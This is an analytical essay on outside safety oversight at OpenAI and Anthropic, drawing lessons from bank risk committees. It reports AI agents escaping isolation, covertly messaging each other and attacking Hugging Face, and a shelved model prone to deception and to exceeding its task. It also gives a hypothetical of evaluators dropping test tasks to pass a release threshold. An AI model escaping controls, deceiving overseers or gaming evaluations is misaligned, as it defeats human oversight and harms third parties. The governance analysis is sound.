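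An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Toner was a party to the dispute, but her account is compatible with that finding, because directors who think an executive is misleading them may lose trust in the executive without objecting to any particular model.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out once employees and investors sided with him. Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted for the dismissal and kept his seat, later joined the company's safety committee.

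### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Chief executive Sam Altman was one of its first four members, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

That September OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models.

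Kolter was the only AI researcher among the four. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added a second, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and had earlier led OpenAI's work on making AI systems act as people intend. The new member also advises the US government's center for AI standards and has promised to stay out of the center's work on OpenAI.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" (Fortune, 2025). That could include a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, or a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

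### The terms of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. It owns 26% of the company and has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority over the nonprofit, agreed not to object to the change if OpenAI accepted certain terms.

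The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) strengthened OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under its terms, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

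When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. These rights don't help him learn about a problem if managers have told no director about it.

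The Foundation has a broader right to information. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation has access to the company's employees, research and models. The company must also provide, free of charge, the help the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

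The terms do not require any committee member to be an expert, whereas the Federal Reserve requires one on a bank's risk committee.

### Limits on the committee's power

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that contains the committee's approval right or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It had also not explained which decisions count as "safety and security," according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The lawyers who wrote this review work for two advocacy groups and oppose the restructuring, which they regard as a major loss for the public. However, they checked the terms one by one and judged OpenAI compliant or probably compliant with many of them.

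It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a company from training or testing a model. The memorandum says the committee oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release. The approval right may give the committee more power than that.

Managers make the first decision about a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene. As of September, however, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not reflect the committee's powers under the October 2025 terms.

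The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority if it gives California's attorney general advance notice. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company's board too. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms offer more protection than earlier proposals, but that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

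To reduce the overlap, the terms gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. The AI researcher who joined in September 2026 appears to fill that role, since the researcher is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. It had also asked for more information or data "many other times," and some of these requests had delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback.

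This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. But it comes from the committee's own chair, and the public does not know when the two formal delays occurred, why the committee asked for them or what the company changed as a result.

A security incident that summer raised doubts about how much information the committee receives. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing found ways to reach the internet without permission. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.

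Not For Private Gain has pieced together what followed from disclosures by OpenAI and others:

- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required."
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.
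- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would have helped only if those problems had been reported to them, and some of the staff who knew the facts did not recognize the danger.

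In response, OpenAI announced new safeguards and a planned update to the Preparedness Framework in August, and slowed its model training in the meantime. Anthropic and Meta models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious.

The committee may also lack the staff to follow such events. Its members are part-time directors, and the lawyers found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety." He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so his answer doesn't show that the committee has no help.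 The company could also be lending it employees under a support agreement that OpenAI has not published.

Staff turnover may have made oversight harder. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and several other safety specialists had left over the previous year.

### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety*). Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond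 what it was supposed to do in order to complete a task.

It is unclear whether the committee or management made the decision. Jain is a manager, and the Preparedness Framework gives Altman the decision on releases, so management probably made it. But the committee might have asked for a delay first, or Jain's team might have expected it to refuse approval. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part. He objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public, and his objection doesn't show who inside OpenAI decided.

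The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons. It isn't evidence that outsiders made it do so.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has less direct control over models but more control over who runs the company. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 with places for five trustees. The trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader.

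Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, whose founders helped select the original group. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

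The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In early October, the LessWrong writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of these four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Dario Amodei could normally break a tie, so the trust's directors could lose a vote even if all three agreed, although the trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

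The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees also have a right to advance notice of board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organization. Two examples it gives are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice would give the trust time to act through its directors, but neither example would cover a safety problem that arises while the company is testing a model.

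According to a personal blog post on DEV Community, which is weak evidence, the trustees also receive regular safety briefings, can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and can approve the reviewers. These powers would be valuable because they would let the trustees get an opinion on safety from someone other than a manager.

### What the share-offering documents add

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The preliminary prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed that October, confirms that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the authorized directors. The trust's share gives it no right to profits and no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally.

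The company's seven founders hold another special share through a company of their own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Together, the trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board, even if every other shareholder objects.

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees can advise the company and choose its directors, but they do not approve individual decisions about its models. If they objected to a release, they would have to persuade managers or directors, or replace enough directors to change the outcome. The board's role in release decisions is also uncertain. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave those decisions to the board.

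Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust fills both of their seats. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 is one of the clearest public examples of the trust using its power.

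Because a single shareholder, the trust, elects most of its directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The trust's power is also limited. In 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new structure. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks its members make it look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

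Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they have no instruction to ignore shareholders' financial interests when safety is at stake.

### The two bodies compared

As of early October, before the share offering, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the trust, so some entries below are unclear.

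| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | The Foundation's board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Members' expertise | Two AI researchers; the others named in 2024 came from technology, the military and law | AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, by Anthropic's description |
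| What they must be told | The chair sees what the company's directors see; managers brief the committee on major models | Advance notice of certain major actions; safety briefings, according to one blog |
| Whom they may question without the chief executive | The Foundation has access to employees; whether the committee can see them alone is not public | Unclear |
| Staff and budget | The company must provide reasonable support; the amount is not public, and no dedicated staff were publicly known in September 2026 | Unclear |
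| What they can stop | The release of a model, and possibly other actions on safety and security | Nothing directly; they can replace most of the directors |
| Who learns if they are overruled | California's attorney general, if the committee's authority changes; no specific duty to report a single case | Investors, if the company's charter changes; otherwise unclear |

Either body could lose an argument with managers without the public finding out. At OpenAI, the person most likely to learn of it is California's attorney general, whose office can meet senior managers every quarter and a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and the first is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in that report when the safety committee had delayed a model and what it knew before the attack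 on Hugging Face, but the terms do not require OpenAI to include either.

Like any listed American company, Anthropic must now tell investors about changes to its charter. This requirement would expose a formal attempt to take away the trust's powers, but it probably wouldn't reveal that managers had gone ahead with a release against the trustees' advice.

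## What the bank evidence predicts for AI safety overseers

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are too new, and publish too little, for outsiders to judge them by results. Banks have had risk committees for much longer, and their record suggests seven predictions about outside safety overseers at AI companies. Some of these predictions are based on comparisons of dozens of banks, and others are based on a few well-documented failures. Testing most of the predictions would require information that AI companies now keep private.

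### Creating a body and choosing its members

Creating an outside body to oversee AI safety will probably change little by itself. Two research groups found no reliable fall in risk at banks that formed a risk committee because the law required it. The groups used different samples, which makes the finding more credible, but neither could rule out a moderate benefit.

Most AI companies seem not to have created a board-level risk committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and found oversight by such a committee at only three. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on this item, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over releases. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved changes to its safety policy but had no designated risk committee. The company had one by October 2026.

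As more companies form committees, researchers can compare each company before and after it formed one. The prediction would be wrong if new committees soon led to delays that managers had not planned. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays, according to its chair. These would count against the prediction if managers would otherwise have gone ahead.

Oversight should work better at companies that want it and choose experts to do it. Among banks that formed a risk committee before the law required one, those with more experts on it had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. But cautious banks may have been more likely to recruit experts. American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, so expertise can make directors bolder as well as better informed.

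Experts seem to find problems that other people would miss. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research (METR 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few responses, imprecise questions and a framing that could have affected the answers. A director without research training might well have accepted the survey.

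Separating the effect of expertise from that of willingness would require a company that gained an expert but otherwise stayed the same. OpenAI's committee gained a second AI researcher in September 2026, but the company was also changing its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, so it will be hard to identify the cause if the committee's questions become sharper.

### The head of safety and the path of bad news

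The rank and reporting line of a company's own head of safety may matter more than the outside oversight body. Banks that paid their chief risk officer (CRO) well relative to the chief executive had lower tail risk between 1995 and 2010. Banks whose CRO reported to the board had much better returns in the crisis, but there were only seven such banks. During the crisis itself, bad loans and tail risk seemed to depend more on having an active risk committee with experienced members than on the CRO's pay, so the evidence that the executive matters more than the oversight body is fairly weak.

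Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, judged from public information that leading AI companies had not appointed a chief risk officer, and that it was unclear whether they had a central risk management team. OpenAI has a head of safety systems, but the title matters less than who can dismiss that person and whether they have ever taken an objection to the committee against the chief executive's wishes.

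Suppose one company has a powerful outside body but a head of safety who answers only to the chief executive, while another has a weaker body that must approve the head of safety's dismissal. It would support the prediction if the second company caught more problems before release. The head of safety's direct reporting line to the overseers adds nothing if nobody uses it, as happened at SVB.

Teams that profit from a project are also likely to hold back bad news when they control the reporting. At Wells Fargo, the retail division kept the number of dismissals out of a presentation that directors had asked for. Investigators traced the omission through emails and interviews, so how it happened is well established, but one case can't show how common such omissions are. AI companies have a similar weakness. Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often test it too, and their wish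 to release it quickly may lead them to play down worrying results, perhaps without realizing it.

After a serious incident, an investigator could compare the date an employee first recorded the problem with the date the overseers heard of it, and find out who wrote the briefing. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test 24 days before the company publicly admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If the committee heard nothing in that time, the delay would only partly fit the prediction, because some of the staff failed to understand what they saw. A separate reporting line helps when someone is hiding a problem, but not when nobody has recognized it.

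### Thresholds that move when they get in the way

Banks have loosened their risk limits in practice when the limits blocked something valuable. JPMorgan changed the model that measured its risk, and SVB changed its assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there. The evidence of what these two banks did is strong, but both got into trouble, so they don't show how often banks stick to limits that cost them money.

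Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised to pause development or release if their safety measures are inadequate for a model's abilities. Schuett notes that a pause would be extremely costly, which gives the people involved a strong incentive to decide that the measures are adequate.

A company can also keep its threshold and change the test. Suppose it will hold back any model that completes more than 20% of a set of 50 dangerous tasks. A new model completes 12, or 24%. Staff then review the tasks and drop five as unrealistic, including four that the model had completed. The model now completes 8 out of 45, or 18%, and the company can release it.

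The staff may have been right about those five tasks. Testing methods for AI are immature and will need many honest revisions, so a revision is not evidence of bad faith. Revisions would be more suspicious if most of them made release easier, or if they came when a valuable model was close to the threshold. Overseers could guard against this by applying a new test only to models that the company has not yet tested.

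The wording of a result near a threshold can matter as much as the threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that put AI's speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version sounded less certain and gave a best guess just under two. Anthropic thought this guess was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

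OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra when the model fell short in alignment tests. This one case is enough to show that companies don't always abandon safety limits. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI held its later models to the same standard on the same tests.

### Compliance work and loyalty

As rules on AI multiply, compliance work may leave overseers less time for their own inquiries. The chairs of 14 bank risk committees estimated that regulatory matters took up a little over half of their meeting time. This is weak evidence, because the chairs relied on memory and disagreed about whether the time was wasted. SVB's long program to meet the rules for large banks is a clearer example of compliance replacing attention to risk.

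The effect should be small at AI companies now and grow as they face more rules. Schuett says boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several groups send them uncoordinated reports. Researchers with access to a committee's agendas could count the items members raised themselves before and after a new rule. The prediction would be wrong if that number held steady, or if the required reports prompted the members' best questions.

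Overseers can be independent of managers without being loyal to the public. In theory, a bank board that serves its shareholders well may approve risks whose costs fall on others. The evidence is mixed. Banks with shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, but financial firms with more independent boards raised more capital, which protected creditors at shareholders' expense.

AI overseers may also sympathize with the people they oversee. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

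Overseers can also approve a risky release because they sincerely care about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible company can push its rivals toward better practices, and can do so more effectively if it is ahead, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An overseer who finds this convincing has a public-spirited reason to approve whatever keeps the company ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is skeptical of letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

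The most informative test would be whether overseers approve a profitable model that would keep the company ahead of its competitors but worries the company's safety staff. Stopping it would be good evidence that they were putting the public first. An approval would be harder to interpret, because they might have honestly judged the danger to be small.

### Protections that AI companies lack

Bankers broadly agree on what value-at-risk means, even though the figure has serious flaws. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that no such agreement exists on how to measure an AI model's safety. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar point about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.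 Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing and verifying before the science can support it.

An overseer who thinks a model is too dangerous may have only an opinion to set against the managers'. SVB had set numerical limits for itself, so supervisors, and later a judge, could point to the breaches. But those limits did not make SVB's directors act, so better measures of AI risk would help only if overseers were willing to use them.

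AI companies also have no equivalent of the capital rules that make a bank's shareholders bear more of its losses. Suppose a company worth 1,000 is considering a new model. The model will probably add 20 to the company's value, but it has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 of harm, and the company would have to pay for as much of that as it could.

| | Chance | Change for shareholders | Change for everyone, including shareholders |
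|---|---|---|---|
| The model works as planned | 99% | +20 | +20 |
| The model causes a disaster | 1% | −1,000 | −5,000 |
| Average | | +9.8 | −30.2 |

A board loyal to shareholders would release the model. If the company had to insure the 4,000 it could not pay, a fair premium would be 40, and shareholders would no longer want the release. Bank capital rules work in a similar direction by making shareholders risk more of their own money. Without such rules, overseers at an AI company may have to argue against a release that is good for its owners.

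Large banks also have government supervisors who watch them all year. In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies, and large banks filed some reports every day. These teams watch boards as well as managers. OpenAI's overseers answer to the attorneys general of two states, but nobody follows their work as closely.

Still, supervisors do not guarantee safety. SVB, Signature and First Republic all failed under federal supervision in the spring of 2023. They were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by assets (not adjusted for inflation). *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) addresses the problem those failures raised.

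### Powers that bank committees do not have

OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety. Their record may show whether Wishnick was right that bank risk committees needed an explicit duty to protect the public. Anthropic's directors only have to balance the public's interests against shareholders', so their record is a weaker test of that claim.

Anthropic's trustees also have no financial interest in the company, whereas SVB's compensation committee tied executives' pay to short-term profits. Having no stake removes one reason for the trustees to tolerate risk, but it may also remove a reason to work hard. The poorly paid directors of Israeli state-controlled companies, for example, seldom asked managers for more information. Trustees who choose their own successors may be similarly passive unless they are strongly committed to the work.

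OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while the Fed's rules do not expressly let a bank's risk committee veto anything. That power could make a chief executive less willing to confide in the committee. In the earlier example based on Adams and Ferreira's model, the executive would confide in a board that interfered up to 40% of the time. If a veto made losing control twice as harmful to the executive, that limit would fall to 20%. A committee with a veto therefore has a greater need for information that doesn't come through the chief executive. OpenAI's committee is part of the Foundation, which has a right of access to the company's staff and research, but the public doesn't know how the Foundation uses that right.

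Legal power may also fail in practice, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to accept his return. A halt of a few weeks would be easier to sustain than a dismissal, because employees and investors would have less to lose.

### Few companies and hidden harms

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six frontier AI companies in the United States. With so few companies, close supervision is affordable, but researchers cannot use the kind of statistics they used for banks.

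Suppose there are six companies, three with strong overseers and three with weak ones, and only the three with weak overseers have serious incidents. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so chance alone would produce this pattern one time in 20. Even a perfect pattern is therefore only moderately strong evidence, and the companies with strong overseers might have been more careful to begin with.

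Share prices won't help much either. Researchers could use them to estimate a bank's tail risk because investors cared about the financial losses the bank might suffer. If an AI model evades its monitors for a week and does no visible damage, its maker's shares may not move. A careless company's shares might even rise if it releases products faster than its rivals. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, and the share prices of Google and Meta mostly reflect their other businesses.

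Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from records of what overseers asked for, what they were told and what changed as a result. Investigators usually see such records only after a disaster. It would be better if overseers published a log of their requests and the companies' responses each year, even if sensitive entries appeared late. The log would also reveal some successes of the kind that secrecy rules keep hidden in banking.

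### Internal audit

Several authors have proposed that AI companies borrow other structures from banks besides the risk committee. Schuett argues that they should have an internal audit team that reports to the board and is independent of senior management. Under this model, which has three lines of defense, the first line builds and sells the products, the second advises and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, checks whether the other two are managing risk properly. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's methods.

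Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. The studies weren't about AI companies, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

The bank cases are less encouraging. Wells Fargo's auditors rated the controls on sales abuse as effective while the abuse was growing, and SVB's auditors left the risk staff out of their audit plans for two years. Schuett proposes that auditors attend meetings and interview staff to check whether a company follows its safety policy in substance or only in form. These methods might well have exposed the problem at Wells Fargo.

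Auditors would also need to understand the technology. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that internal audit teams may lack expertise, particularly in technical risks. Hiring outside specialists could help but would let more people see a company's secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between security and independence, and warns that frequent audits can create too much friction.

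Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that may not be sufficient, and he acknowledges that managers can capture it. That seems about right. Audit costs little compared with training a model, but the banks show that auditors can ask the wrong questions even when they examine the right department.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

Direct access to staff would let overseers hear from them without going through managers. At Wells Fargo, a regional manager who told the CRO that sales goals were unrealistic soon got a call from her boss telling her to stop. Overseers who want candid answers therefore have to protect the staff who give them.

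A confidential channel for complaints is one form of protection. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power. A research lead wants to release the model and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Schuett suggests that internal audit could receive such reports because it is outside the management chain.

A confidential channel is better at helping frightened employees report problems than at helping a company understand the reports. Wells Fargo received many complaints about sales abuse, but it needed someone to work out what they meant and tell the directors. An AI company whose hotline receives many reports could have the same problem.

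Three dismissals at OpenAI show how quickly outside access can become contentious. In October 2026 the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident independently. Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of the way he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email through access that it had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove.

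OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

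Many of the employees' former colleagues probably can't tell either, and that uncertainty alone could make them more careful about talking to outsiders. The three wrote in a joint letter that current employees were "afraid to speak". An overseer could reduce this fear by reviewing in advance any dismissal of an employee who had dealt with the overseer. Bank of America's risk committee has a comparable power over the removal of the bank's chief risk officer. The review would also protect the company if the dismissal was justified, because someone outside management would have seen the evidence.

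### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposal that borrows most directly from banking came from Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading AI company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The other four were risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development.

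Anthropic has started to do this voluntarily. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access and would publish their results. Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

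The best argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the argument is sound. A committee that concentrates on releases could miss these risks too.

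SE Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. The last objection is the most serious. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the power to obtain private information combined with the discretion to act on it. A bank supervisor has both by law. METR can obtain private information only because Anthropic allows it, and can do little in response except publish.

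The limits of publishing became clear within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

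The access therefore made METR less dependent on what managers chose to say publicly, but the public still has to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Anthropic's trustees and directors don't have to, because they could see the full version with little commercial risk. That would give them technical evidence that managers had not selected, which might be the most useful thing embedded evaluators could provide to an outside safety overseer.

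The bank evidence suggests SE Gyges is right that authority matters but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. Supervisors' private letters to Wells Fargo and SVB achieved little, whereas the public cap on Wells Fargo's growth probably helped get its risk management fixed. Newspaper articles also pushed Wells Fargo's board to act, although the newspaper had no authority over the bank. An evaluator that can publish unwelcome findings may have some of the same influence, if the company can't redact the most embarrassing parts.

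Giving evaluators legal authority would answer much of the objection, but the companies' proposals differ on this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan for regulation could not block a release. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

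Wills acknowledges that supervisors can become too deferential to an industry that pays much better than government, and that they may use their discretion arbitrarily. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, tries to explain why supervisors often do well despite limited accountability. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* adds that even a large supervisory team has to rely on the company to select and organize information, because there is far too much to read. Government evaluators would therefore still depend to some extent on the company for information, as bank directors do.

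*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry-funded body that could pay market wages. Each AI company would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency, and the companies would lend it staff to help write audit rules. These staff would bring knowledge that outsiders lack, but they would be writing rules for employers they expected to return to. The paper defends the arrangement on the grounds that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process would at least be visible. That is a fair point about rule-making, but it is less reassuring when the body might have to tell a company on its own board to stop a release.

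The hardest test for embedded evaluators will be whether they can publish a serious problem that a company wanted to keep quiet and still have access a year later.
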